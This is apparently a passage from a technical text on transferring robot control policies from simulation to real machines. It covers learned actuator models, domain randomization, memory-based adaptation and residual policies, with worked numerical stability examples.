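*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used a learned model for the badly understood actuators of ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Ordinary rigid-body equations describe the robot's legs well, but each of its twelve joints has an actuator with a spring, internal control loops and several delays. An earlier physical model of this actuator needed nearly a hundred parameters.

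The team trained a small neural network to predict a joint's torque from its current position error and velocity, and from their values 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. To collect the data, they moved the robot's feet in sine waves at 1 to 25 cycles per second while pushing the robot by hand. They gathered over a million samples in less than four minutes because all twelve actuators supplied data at once. The wide range of frequencies was essential because the simulated robot oscillated unnaturally during training when the range was narrower. On held-out data, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model of an ideal actuator that responds instantly.

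Hwangbo and colleagues used the same training procedure with an ideal actuator model, a physical model that they had tuned for more than a week, and the learned model. On the real robot, the policies trained with the first two shook the legs violently and fell before completing a step, while the policy trained with the learned model walked for five minutes without a failure. The comparison is unusually clear evidence that correcting the actuator model improved transfer, because it was made on the real robot and only the actuator model changed. A separate high-speed policy reached 1.5 metres per second on the robot, compared with 1.58 in simulation.

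The method needs torque measurements, which many robots don't provide. It also assumes that the actuators are independent, and Hwangbo and colleagues caution that this assumption could fail for hydraulic cylinders that share a pressure reservoir.

### Swift and ASAP

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, corrected both the physics and the perception in their simulator. Their drone, Swift, flies using an onboard camera and motion sensor, but at racing speed the images blur and its position estimate drifts. The team first flew a simulator-trained policy using accurate positions from an external motion-capture system, and recorded three runs totalling about 50 seconds. From these runs they calculated a perception residual, which is the difference between the onboard estimates and the true states, and a dynamics residual,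 which is the difference between real and simulated accelerations.

The dynamics errors were largely repeatable, so the simulator averaged the errors from the five most similar recorded situations. The perception errors were random but persisted over time, so the team fitted Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole functions, and sampled new, smoothly varying drift from them for training. The policy then trained further in the corrected simulator.

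Swift raced three champion pilots, winning five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from flying slower.

The races show that the complete system works, but not how much the residuals contributed. Kaufmann and colleagues tested that only in simulation. Swift finished in every setting, but three other methods could not complete a single lap once realistic aerodynamics or perception noise was added: a policy without the residuals, a policy trained on random variations, and a model-predictive controller following a precomputed path. The tests favoured Swift because their perception noise came from the same fitted model it had trained on. When the other methods were given that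 noise model too, they completed more of the track, but still only Swift finished reliably.

*ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to the simulator's input. The team trained a policy in simulation to make a Unitree G1 humanoid imitate human movements such as jumps, then recorded the real robot's attempts with motion capture. Replaying the real robot's commands in the simulator produced different motions. A second network, the delta-action model, learned to adjust each command so that the simulator's next state matched the recorded one, with a penalty for large adjustments. For example, if the real robot can't jump because its motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the network reduces the leg commands until the simulated robot can't jump either. The team then froze this network, continued training the original policy in the corrected simulator and removed the network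 before running the policy on the robot.

Gao and colleagues report that the retrained policy tracked movements on the real robot better than the original. They also report lower tracking errors than with system identification, randomised training or a learned correction to the simulator's output. However, a correction to the commands can change only what the joints can influence. While a humanoid is in the air, no joint command alters the path of its centre of mass, so the delta-action model could not correct an error in that path.

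### New behaviour and ageing machines

A fitted simulator, like one learned from logs, can be less accurate in states missing from its data, and a new policy usually visits some of those states. On the ANYmal robot, the actuator network's error rose from 0.74 newton-metres on held-out data from the sine-wave experiment to 0.97 on data from the trained walking policies, an increase of about 30 per cent. The network was still good enough for walking, but the first figure would have understated its error in use. The only direct check is to run the new policy on the plant, with protection if necessary, and measure the errors again.

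Kaufmann and colleagues did this for Swift, measuring new residuals while the corrected policy flew and then training the policy once more. In simulation, lap times changed by about 0.02 seconds and the distance from the gate centres by about 9 centimetres, so one round of fitting had been nearly enough. That result holds for one track and one set of visual conditions. They warn that the system can fail if the surroundings look different from those in the training data.

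The plant also changes over time. Hwangbo and colleagues ran the same ANYmal policies for more than three months, during which the robot's changes included about 2 kilograms of extra equipment and a drive with a spring three times as stiff. All the policies continued to work. They had also been trained on 30 versions of the robot with different masses and dimensions, so this robustness can't be attributed to the actuator network alone.

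In other plants, feedback can hide the drift. Suppose dirt on the room's cooling coil halves the effect of each unit of cooling, from $B = -0.2$ to $-0.1$, with $A = 0.02$. A controller with an integral term will still hold the room at 22 °C, but it will need a command of 2 instead of 1. The temperature record looks normal, but the old simulator, given the new command, predicts that the room is cooling by 0.2 °C a minute.

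## Training on many varied simulators

Some physical parameters stay uncertain even after careful simulator fitting, and others drift as the machine ages. Domain randomization addresses both problems by training one policy across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters. Because the policy must handle a range of masses, frictions and delays, it has a good chance of working on the real machine if the machine's values fall within that range.

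### The objective and the procedure

The designer chooses a distribution $p(\xi)$ over the uncertain parameters $\xi$. With $J(\pi,\xi)$ again for the expected return, training looks for

$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

The plant enters this formula only through the choice of $p$, so choosing $p$ takes most of the engineering judgment.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a random target on a table. Their procedure is typical:

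1. Draw a target and a full set of simulator parameters.
2. Run the current policy in that simulator for one episode of 100 steps, or about four seconds.
3. Compute the rewards and store the run together with its parameters.
4. Use a batch of stored runs to improve the policy and the value network, a second network that predicts future reward.
5. Draw new parameters and repeat.

They varied 95 parameters. The mass of each arm segment ranged from 0.25 to 4 times its default, the damping of each joint from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and the puck's mass from 0.1 to 0.4 kg (the real one weighed about 0.2 kg). For quantities like these, they drew values on a logarithmic scale, so that half the default was as likely as double.

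How often the simulator changes each parameter also matters. Masses and friction stayed fixed for a whole episode, since a real puck's mass doesn't change during a push. Sensor noise and the time between commands varied at every step. If the simulator also redrew friction at every step, the policy could not use past measurements to predict later friction.

Designers usually centre each range on a measured or fitted value and make it about as wide as their uncertainty. The distributions that system identification produces are a good starting point. Many implementations draw each parameter independently, even though this causes problems with linked parameters such as the chilled room's $A$ and $B$.

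### Average case and worst case

The controller with the highest average score can still be unstable in some simulators, and which controller scores highest can depend on the range of simulators used. In the delayed feedback loop from earlier, a gain of 400 is stable for delays up to 3.4 milliseconds and a gain of 200 for delays up to 6.0. Suppose a stable run scores 100 with the faster gain of 400 and 80 with the gain of 200, and an unstable run scores 0. If the simulated delays are spread evenly between 0 and 4 milliseconds, the gain of 400 has the higher average, 85, although it is unstable in 15 per cent of the simulators. If the range extends to 5 milliseconds, its average drops to 68, and the gain of 200 is chosen for the plant instead.

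Worst-case training instead maximises the lowest score over the set of possible plants, $\max_\pi \min_\xi J(\pi,\xi)$. In the example, it selects the gain of 200 for both ranges. But if the range extends to 12 milliseconds, every fixed gain fails on at least one plant, so all the gains tie with a worst score of 0. The worst case depends only on which plants are in the set, not on how likely they are. Work on robust Markov decision processes derives guarantees from this criterion.

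A designer can also make average-case training more cautious by penalising failure more heavily. If an unstable run scores −100 instead of 0, the gain of 400 averages only 70 over the range up to 4 milliseconds, which is lower than the average for the gain of 200.

### From random images to random physics

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. The training images were all crude renderings in which every surface had a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern. The lights, the camera position and up to ten distracting objects also varied. On 480 real webcam images of eight shapes, the average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation.

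The training images needed variety but not realistic textures. Accuracy fell sharply when they contained fewer than 1,000 textures. When they contained no distracting objects, the error on real scenes with such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Adding noise to the images made almost no difference. With two of the detectors and ordinary motion-planning software, a robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes. The planner rather than a learned policy moved the arm, so this was a success only for randomized perception.

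Peng and colleagues then showed that a policy trained with randomized physics could transfer to a real robot arm. Their best policy, which had a memory, succeeded in 89 per cent of 28 trials on the arm, close to its 91 per cent in simulation. A policy trained without randomization failed all ten trials. It also had no memory, so the fair comparison is with the memoryless policy trained with randomization, which succeeded in 67 per cent of 12 trials.

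Peng and colleagues also trained policies with one parameter or group of parameters held fixed. Fixing the time between commands cut success on the real arm from 89 to 29 per cent, and removing sensor noise cut it to 25 per cent. Fixing the puck's friction or the arm's masses had a smaller effect, reducing success to 48 and 64 per cent respectively. These figures come from only 12 to 28 trials each, but the large effect of timing agrees with the delay example.

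### OpenAI's robot hand

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a machine that is much harder to control, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 joints. The hand had to turn a block to one random orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one goal or reached 50 goals in a row. The team at OpenAI centred many of the ranges on calibrated values and kept most ranges narrower than those for the puck. For example, they varied friction by up to 30 per cent either way.

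They trained five policies with different groups of variations and ran each ten times on the real hand. They alternated between the policies so that wear on the hand would affect all of them alike.

| Variations in training | Median goals in a row | Mean | Range over ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 18.8 | 1–50 |
| All except sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 1–45 |
| All except physics parameters | 2 | 3.5 | 1–7 |
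| All except added effects | 2 | 3.5 | 0–16 |
| None | 0 | 1.1 | 0–6 |

The "added effects" were things the physics engine did not model, such as slack in the motors, delayed commands, tracking markers that briefly disappeared, and small random forces on the block. They mattered as much as the physics parameters. Even the best policy was far less reliable on the real hand than in simulation, where its median was 50.

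Learning the task in a single simulator took about 3 years of simulated experience, and reaching the same performance with all the variations took about 100 years. On 6,144 processor cores, the variations increased training time from 1.5 hours to 50 hours.

The team also withheld some measurements from the policy, including those from the touch sensors in the hand's fingertips, so that it would not learn to depend on an unrealistic simulation of them. The touch sensors' readings change with temperature and air pressure, and the simulator could not reproduce those errors.

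### Ranges that widen automatically

Choosing the ranges for the hand took months of trial on the real machine. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice as follows:

1. Start with a single simulator at the calibrated values, so every range has zero width.
2. Pick one end of one parameter's range, fix the parameter there and draw the others from their current ranges.
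3. Run the policy and record its score. Once there are enough scores for that end of the range, average them.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, widen the range at that end by a fixed amount. If it is below a lower threshold, narrow it.
5. Meanwhile, keep training the policy on simulators drawn from the current ranges.

Training therefore begins with an easy problem that gradually gets harder. When the team instead trained new policies on fixed ranges from the start, wider ranges made learning slower.

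On the block task, the team compared automatic ranges with the hand-chosen ranges of 2018, using the same network and about 14 days of training for each. The policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 goals in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand, while the policy with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 and 13.3. Choosing by simulated score would therefore have selected the wrong policy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hand-chosen ranges, because the hardware had changed since 2018 and nobody had retuned them. The original 2018 policy dropped from an average of 18.8 goals to 4.0 on the modified hand, which shows that a few repairs and upgrades can undo good transfer.

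For the Rubik's Cube, ordinary software computed the sequence of moves, and the policy only carried them out. In each trial, the hand started with a solved cube and applied a fixed scramble of 26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube, which is as hard for the hand as solving the cube. The table shows the share of ten trials that completed at least 15 face turns and the share that completed all 26.

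| Policy | How the system sensed the faces | Average steps completed (turns and flips) | 15 face turns | 26 face turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
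| Same policy as above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Almost every cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter-turns, so the last column describes an extreme case. Its 20 per cent success rate is based on two successes in ten trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. The policies trained for months were also trained with more computing power and redesigned several times, so their advantage can't be attributed to wider ranges alone.

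The algorithm widens a parameter's range when the policy performs well in simulation, without using any evidence about the physical system. Here it widened the range for gravity to between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, but it can't add a parameter that nobody thought to include.

### Why memory matters

A policy with memory can identify which plant it is controlling. Suppose training covers the two versions of the chilled room that fitted the steady log equally well. Under the same controller with gain $K$, a deviation from 22 °C changes each minute by a factor of $0.98 - 0.2K$ in the first room and $0.95 - 0.5K$ in the second. The ideal gains, which make these factors zero, are 4.9 and 1.9.

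A memoryless policy with a fixed gain can't have the right gain for both rooms. At $K = 2.76$, a deviation of 1 degree shrinks in either room to 0.43 degrees after one minute, 0.18 after two and 0.08 after three. A policy with memory can start with the same gain. After one minute, the first room is still 0.43 degrees too warm and the second is 0.43 degrees too cold. The policy identifies the room from this error, switches to the right gain and removes the remaining deviation in the next minute. After later disturbances, it can use the right gain immediately.

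*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes sets of linear systems for which no single fixed gain on the current state can stabilise every system, but a controller that combines a few recent measurements can.

Most of these policies use a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal memory at every step. The puck policy had one, and on the real arm it did better than a memoryless network that received the last eight states and commands as input (89 against 70 per cent). On the robot hand, the median was 13 goals with memory and 3 to 3.5 without, although Andrychowicz and colleagues ran these trials at different times. They also found that after five seconds of simulated handling, the contents of the memory correctly predicted in 80 per cent of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average, even though nobody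 had trained the network to estimate size.

Akkaya and colleagues tested this adaptation in 10,000 simulated runs of their Rubik's Cube policy. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. When they erased the policy's memory after the tenth flip, the next flips slowed down and then sped up again. The slowdown was smaller than at the start of a run, partly because the cube already sat well in the hand, so only some of the early slowness came from not having adapted to the physics. They also disabled a random joint partway through some runs. Failures jumped and then declined as the policy adjusted, but it never did quite as well as when the joint had been broken from the start.

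### Training with privileged information

A simulator contains the true friction, mass and position of everything in it. Training can use these values, even though the policy cannot access them when it controls the physical system.

The simplest way is to give it to the critic, which is the value network in the puck procedure. The critic estimates whether a command led to more reward than expected. Its estimates are better if its inputs include the puck's mass, because it can then separate the effect of a heavy puck from that of a bad command. Only training uses the critic, so the plant doesn't need to supply these inputs. Peng and colleagues gave their critic all the simulator's parameters, and OpenAI's critic received exact joint angles and velocities that the hand could not measure reliably.

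In teacher-student training, a teacher policy first learns the task with privileged inputs, and a student then learns to produce similar commands from measurements that the plant does have. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, a paper from February 2026, uses this method to train humanoid robots to fall safely and stand up again. The teacher trained on 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, and the student, which uses a depth camera, trained on 512. The student then ran on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training.

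*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a well-known variant, Rapid Motor Adaptation, for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. In this variant, the student imitates the teacher's description of the situation instead of its commands.

In the first phase, a small encoder network compresses 17 values describing the simulated world, such as the payload, the strength of each motor, the friction and the local ground height, into eight numbers. The base policy receives these eight numbers along with the robot's state and previous command, and reinforcement learning trains both networks together. The friction, payload and other parameters change during an episode, on average once every 250 steps (2.5 seconds). This phase took about 24 hours on one desktop computer.

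In the second phase, an adaptation module learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of states and commands. The simulator provides their true values, so this is ordinary supervised learning. Training took three hours. During this phase, the base policy walks using the module's estimates, which are poor at first. If it used the true values, the module would be trained only on smooth walking and would not learn what to do after a stumble.

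Both networks are frozen on the real robot. The base policy issues commands 100 times a second, and the module updates its estimate ten times a second. The true friction or mass doesn't have to be recoverable from the eight numbers. If two combinations of parameters require the same commands, the module doesn't have to distinguish between them, which avoids much of the identifiability problem in fitting a simulator.

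In simulated tests with parameter ranges somewhat wider than in training, RMA succeeded in 73.5 per cent of runs. A policy that knew the true parameters succeeded in 76.2 per cent, plain randomization in 62.4 per cent, and a version that tried to estimate the 17 parameters directly in 56.5 per cent. On the real robot, RMA carried up to 12 kg, although it had trained with at most 6 kg, and walked over sand and mud without a failure. It walked down a flight of outdoor steps in 70 per cent of trials. With the adaptation module switched off, the robot mostly stayed upright under heavy loads but did not move forward. To protect the hardware, Kumar and colleagues did not test plain randomization on the robot, so the evidence that it performs worse than RMA comes only from simulation.

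A student that imitates its teacher can learn a poor compromise when the teacher acts on something the student can't know yet. In the two-room example, a teacher that knows the room uses a gain of 4.9 or 1.9. A student in its first minute can only imitate the average, 3.4, which falls 0.30 degrees short in one room and overshoots by 0.75 in the other. The best compromise has an error of 0.43 degrees in both. Further reinforcement learning on the student's own inputs can correct this, because it rewards the student for results rather than for matching the teacher.

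### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) asked in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* how much reward a policy trained with domain randomization can lose compared with the best policy for the actual plant. In their basic setting, one of $M$ simulators matches the plant exactly, but nobody knows which. Let $L_m(\pi)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ loses on simulator $m$ compared with the best policy for that simulator. This loss is a different quantity from the performance gap.

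A short argument shows why training on the average can help on one unknown plant. No loss is negative, so the loss on the plant is at most the sum of the losses on all $M$ simulators. The policy with the highest average return also has the lowest average loss, and therefore

$$L_{\text{plant}}(\pi_{\text{DR}}) \;\le\; M \cdot \min_\pi \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_m(\pi).$$

It is then enough to find any policy with a low average loss. One candidate first experiments to find out which plant it has, then acts optimally. Chen and colleagues also reduce the problem to designing such learning algorithms. They prove that if every two simulators differ clearly in at least one situation, the loss over an episode of $H$ steps grows no faster than $\log^3 H$. Without that condition, or for infinitely many simulators that vary smoothly enough, the loss grows roughly like $\sqrt{H}$. An episode 100 times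 as long then has about ten times the total loss, so the loss per step falls to about a tenth.

These results depend on the policy having memory. A memoryless policy in the two rooms incurs the loss from its compromise again after every disturbance, so with regular disturbances its total loss grows in proportion to $H$.

The theory makes strong assumptions. The plant must be in the simulated set, training must find the policy that performs best on average across that set, and the controller must be able to get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. Chen and colleagues prove that without this last condition the loss can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate. The guarantee therefore does not cover plants where a mistake made while identifying the dynamics is irreversible. For example, a tokamak that loses its plasma cannot get it back within the same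 shot, whereas a robot arm that misses a puck can try again.

### What wide ranges cost and what they miss

Wide ranges can make a policy too cautious. In the delay example, extending the range from 4 to 5 milliseconds changed the best gain from 400 to 200. If the plant's true delay is only 1 millisecond, the lower gain scores 80 instead of 100. Kumar and colleagues attribute the weaker results of plain randomization to the same effect, since it learned a very conservative way of walking. A policy with memory can become less cautious once it has identified the plant, but training still takes longer, and it may never succeed if the ranges are too wide.

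Varying the simulator's parameters also cannot make up for an effect that the simulator lacks. OpenAI's robot hand sometimes got stuck when the edge of an object caught in a screw hole that the simulator didn't model. The hand managed only a few rotations in a row with a ball, perhaps because the team had not varied any parameters related to rolling.

Some policies cope with conditions absent from their training. The puck policy still succeeded in 91 per cent of trials with a packet of crisps stuck under the puck. RMA coped with foam, sand and stairs without having trained on them, likely because these surfaces affected the robot's measurements much as some simulated combination of friction, load and uneven ground would. Policies can't be relied on to cope with an effect that resembles nothing in their training.

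A physical system can also leave the range covered in training while it is operating. In *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026), a G1 humanoid picks up and carries objects, guided by a depth camera on its head. The team tilted the neck about 10 degrees upward by hand and relied on varied camera positions in training to make the controller tolerate the imprecision. When the robot bent down, the neck sometimes moved away from that angle, and the camera produced depth images unlike any from training.

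### Robots trained only in simulation in 2026

By 2026, some teams were training robots to handle a wide variety of objects using only simulated data. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes one example, a family of policies called MolmoBot from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In real-world tests with a stationary robot, MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2 per cent of trials, more than double the rate of the strongest competitor, π0.5-DROID. The simulator covers only rigid objects and objects with joints, such as drawers, and not cloth or other soft materials. MolmoBot's developers also expect that reliable use may require data from the place where the robot will work, including data on its failures there.

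Such percentages depend heavily on the choice of objects. *FetchMan* (2026), which trains a G1 to walk to objects and pick them up, notes that MolmoBot's success rate on its own data was 100 per cent for bowls but 66.8 per cent for a diverse set of objects.

FetchMan's training begins with a scripted controller that performs the task in simulation across hundreds of thousands of scenes and objects. A policy first learns to imitate these demonstrations, but its success levels off well below what is possible. The team attributes this to the script moving through phases that the policy can't observe, the same weakness that affects a student with a privileged teacher. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy beyond the script, in simulation and on the real robot, where it receives no further training. A version that follows text instructions and handles several kinds of object is still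 preliminary.

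## Adding a learned correction to a classical controller

Most plants already have a controller that works tolerably well. Instead of replacing it, a team can leave it running and train a policy that only adds a correction to its commands:

$$u = u_b(x) + r(x).$$

Here $x$ stands for the measurements, $u_b$ is the baseline controller and $r$ is the residual policy, usually a small neural network. In the chilled room, a PID loop would still set the valve, and the residual might open it slightly further when the computers' load is about to rise.

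*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks* (2019) uses a very simple baseline controller, which moves a robot's gripper with a command proportional to its distance from the goal. *Residual MPC* (2025) uses a more elaborate one, a model-predictive controller for legged robots.

### Training a residual

A freshly initialised network would add random commands to the baseline controller's. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, avoid this by setting the weights of the network's last layer to zero. The residual is then zero everywhere, so the combined controller initially matches the baseline. Training treats the baseline as part of the plant, so it can use any reinforcement learning method for continuous commands.

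The first updates can still make control worse. The critic, the network that estimates future reward, starts out untrained, so its errors push the residual in wrong directions. Silver and colleagues therefore train the critic alone until its error falls below a threshold. Success rates still dropped early in training before recovering, though a stricter threshold made the drop smaller. The drop is harmless in a simulator, but on a physical plant the controller would perform worse than the baseline alone until it recovered.

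Designers usually also limit the residual's size by clipping it or multiplying it by a small factor. Applying a smooth squashing function such as tanh to the sum of both commands, rather than to the residual alone, changes the baseline's command even when the residual is zero. A baseline command of 0.8, for example, becomes 0.66. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this by truncating the distribution of commands at the limits, so that with a zero residual the most likely command is still the baseline's.

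The correction can be trained in a simulator, on the plant, or on both in turn. The simulator has to include the baseline and everything between it and the motors. In *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026), which corrects a policy learned from human demonstrations, the simulator runs the same low-level controller and safety stops as the real robot.

### The papers of 2018

Two groups published the idea independently in December 2018. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) trained the residual on a real robot arm. The arm had to insert a block between two standing blocks without moving them or tipping them over. A hand-designed controller guided the gripper to the goal, and the residual learned to handle contact, which is hard to model. The reward penalised distance from the goal and any tilt or displacement of the standing blocks.

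With the standing blocks aligned, the hand-designed controller succeeded in 20 of 20 trials, both alone and with the learned residual. After the team randomly turned the blocks by up to 20 degrees, the controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials alone and 15 of 20 with the residual. The residual had learned to nudge the blocks into place, which took about 8,000 samples, or three hours on the robot. In an easier version with the standing blocks fixed, the team started from a policy trained in simulation, and residual learning on the real arm solved the task in under 1,000 steps.

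Johannink and colleagues also added a constant bias to the commands and found that the residual learned to counteract it. An integral term in the classical controller would also remove a constant bias, so this result is weak evidence for the value of learning.

Silver and colleagues used no hardware. They took controllers with known flaws and trained residuals for them on six simulated tasks. Five of these have success rates, all approximate:

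| Task | Flaw in the baseline | Baseline alone | With residual | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | Coarse, hurried planning | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a slippery cube | Tuned for over five times the friction | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick and place | Gains too high, so it oscillates | 50% | 100% | 100%, with nearly ten times the data |
| Drag a cube with a hook | Sensitive to sensor noise | 15% | 80% | Fails |
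| Drag varied objects over bumps | Designed for a cube on a flat table | 55% | Just under 80% | No better than chance |

The slippery cube task most resembles a transfer problem, because the baseline controller worked almost perfectly at the friction it was tuned for. In the sixth task, the residual improved on a controller that planned with a learned model.

To test whether the baseline helps only by exposing the learner to useful actions, the team also trained a policy from scratch that sometimes executed the baseline's commands during training. This policy learned the plain pushing task almost as fast as the residual policy did. It did poorly on the noisy hook task, so adding the two commands together was itself important there.

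### What a limit on the residual guarantees

Take a plant whose deviation from the target grows by 20 per cent per step if nothing corrects it, $x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) + 0.5\,u(k)$, and give it the baseline $u_b = -0.8x$. With the residual added, the loop becomes

$$x(k+1) = c\,x(k) + b\,r(k), \qquad c = 0.8,\quad b = 0.5.$$

Let the residual be at most 0.2 in size. If it stays at 0.2, the deviation stops changing when $x = 0.8x + 0.1$, which gives $x = 0.5$. No other sequence of residuals can do worse. Starting from zero, the deviation is a sum of past residuals with shrinking weights, so

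$$|x(k)| \;\le\; b\,r_{\max}\left(1 + |c| + |c|^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{b\,r_{\max}}{1-|c|} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.2} = 0.5.$$

This calculation uses no information about the neural network, so the same bound holds even if the residual is badly trained or random. This is very unusual for a learned controller. An engineer can also use the formula in reverse to set the residual's limit. If the plant tolerates a deviation of only 0.3, the limit has to be 0.12.

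The largest possible deviation depends on the absolute value of $c$. If $c$ were −0.8, the baseline would overshoot at every step. A constant residual of 0.2 would then shift the state by only 0.06, but a residual that alternated between 0.2 and −0.2 could build up a deviation of 0.5. A test with constant residuals would therefore underestimate the largest deviation by a factor of nine.

Limiting the residual's output restricts how much it can help as much as how much it can harm. Suppose a steady disturbance adds 0.15 to the deviation at each step. With the baseline controller alone, the deviation settles at 0.75. The residual can cancel at most 0.1 of the disturbance per step, so the deviation still settles at 0.25.

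### How the guarantee fails

The bound assumes that the actuator delivers whatever the two controllers command. Suppose it can deliver only commands between −0.3 and 0.3. At a deviation of 0.75, the full command just offsets the deviation's growth, and beyond that point no controller can bring the state back. A sudden disturbance of 0.3 does no harm when the state is at zero. If the residual has already pushed the state to 0.5, the same disturbance takes it to 0.8, and the deviation keeps growing even if the residual is switched off at once. The actuator's range can also shrink during operation, for example when a battery's voltage drops. If the range fell to ±0.2, the limit for recovery would fall to 0.5, which is as far as the residual alone can push the state.

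The bound also holds only if the baseline is stable on the real plant, and $c = 0.8$ may be true only of the simulator. If deviations on the real plant grow by 35 per cent per step, $c$ is 0.95. The loop is still stable, but the bound rises from 0.5 to 2. If they grow by 50 per cent, $c$ is 1.1 and there is no bound. The residual would then have to stabilise the plant itself, and with a limit of 0.2 it could do so only for deviations below 1.

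The argument can fail for a nonlinear system even where the baseline is stable. Let the loop be $x(k+1) = 0.8x + 0.15x^2 + 0.5r$. For small deviations it behaves like the linear loop, and the baseline alone corrects any positive deviation below 1.33. But with a constant residual of 0.2, the state rises by at least 0.03 per step, passes 1.33 and grows without bound. Contact is an extreme case, since a difference of a few millimetres can tip over a block, and no later correction will stand it up again.

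An integral term in the baseline causes a different problem. It slowly cancels any constant residual, so a residual meant to save electricity by letting the room sit at 23 °C has no lasting effect. The conflict is worse if the residual also accumulates errors, as a policy with memory can. Suppose the baseline controls a thermometer by the door and the residual controls one by the racks, both with a target of 22 °C, but the rack thermometer always reads half a degree higher. Both readings can't be 22 °C. If the baseline and residual integrate at the same rate, the readings settle at 21.75 °C by the door and 22.25 °C by the racks, while the baseline keeps reducing the cooling and the residual keeps increasing it. The temperatures look steady until the residual reaches its limit. After that, it can't add any cooling when the racks need it, and if an operator switches it off, the valve command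 jumps by the full limit. Adding an integral term to a policy, as the EXL-50U team did in simulation, therefore requires checking whether the baseline already has one.

One solution is to have the residual shift the baseline's target instead of its command, with a limit in degrees on the shift. *Residual Compliant Policy* does this for a robot arm. Its residual shifts only the position that the low-level controller tracks, while the original policy still sets the hand's orientation and stiffness.

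### Limits that depend on the state

A single limit on the residual is often too loose in some situations and too tight in others. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) switches the residual off near the target, leaving only a controller already certified as stable. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher, 2023) activates its residual only in certain regions, such as abnormal operation, and tests it on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. In *Hybrid Residual Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Book Insertion* (2026), the baseline controller advances a book into the shelf only when the book is well aligned. The residual can, within its range, increase, reduce or redirect each movement.

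*Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) calculates the limit from a stability condition, assuming that the correction points in the worst possible direction. This assumption is cautious because training rewards the policy for cancelling the disturbance. If the real disturbance exceeds the allowance for it, the arm settles further from its target, at a distance proportional to the square root of the effective disturbance. The true disturbance can't be measured on the hardware, so some quantities in the calculation come from a simulator fitted to the robot, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that fit.

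Strict protection can also leave the residual with little effect. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) describes an earlier system in which a safety filter, a form of run-time monitor, screened the residual's commands. On arms with many joints, the filter was active up to about 70 per cent of the time.

### Correcting a frozen policy

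The baseline can also be a fixed learned policy. In *SPARR*, Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to insert small parts into sockets, then trained a residual for each policy on a real arm. They chose ten tasks on which the simulated success rate exceeded 99 per cent. On the real arm, errors of up to a millimetre in the estimated socket position misdirected these policies. The residual used camera images and measured forces instead of that estimate, so it had the information needed to correct the error.

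The team ran each simulation-trained policy with random noise until it had 20 successful runs, then trained the residual for half an hour on these runs and new attempts. Success rates reached 95 to 100 per cent, a relative gain of 38.4 per cent, which implies that the original policies succeeded roughly 70 per cent of the time. SERL, a method that learns a whole policy on the robot, performed poorly with the same half hour of training and 20 successful runs. A related method did about as well as the residual, but needed a person to demonstrate the task and intervene frequently.

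Guo, Akinola and colleagues note that factories typically require a success rate of at least 95 per cent. They ran only 20 trials per task, and even 20 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of 14 per cent. The residual was also less reliable on an unfamiliar task, succeeding in 80 per cent of trials at inserting a 4-millimetre peg when the hole was hardly visible to the cameras.

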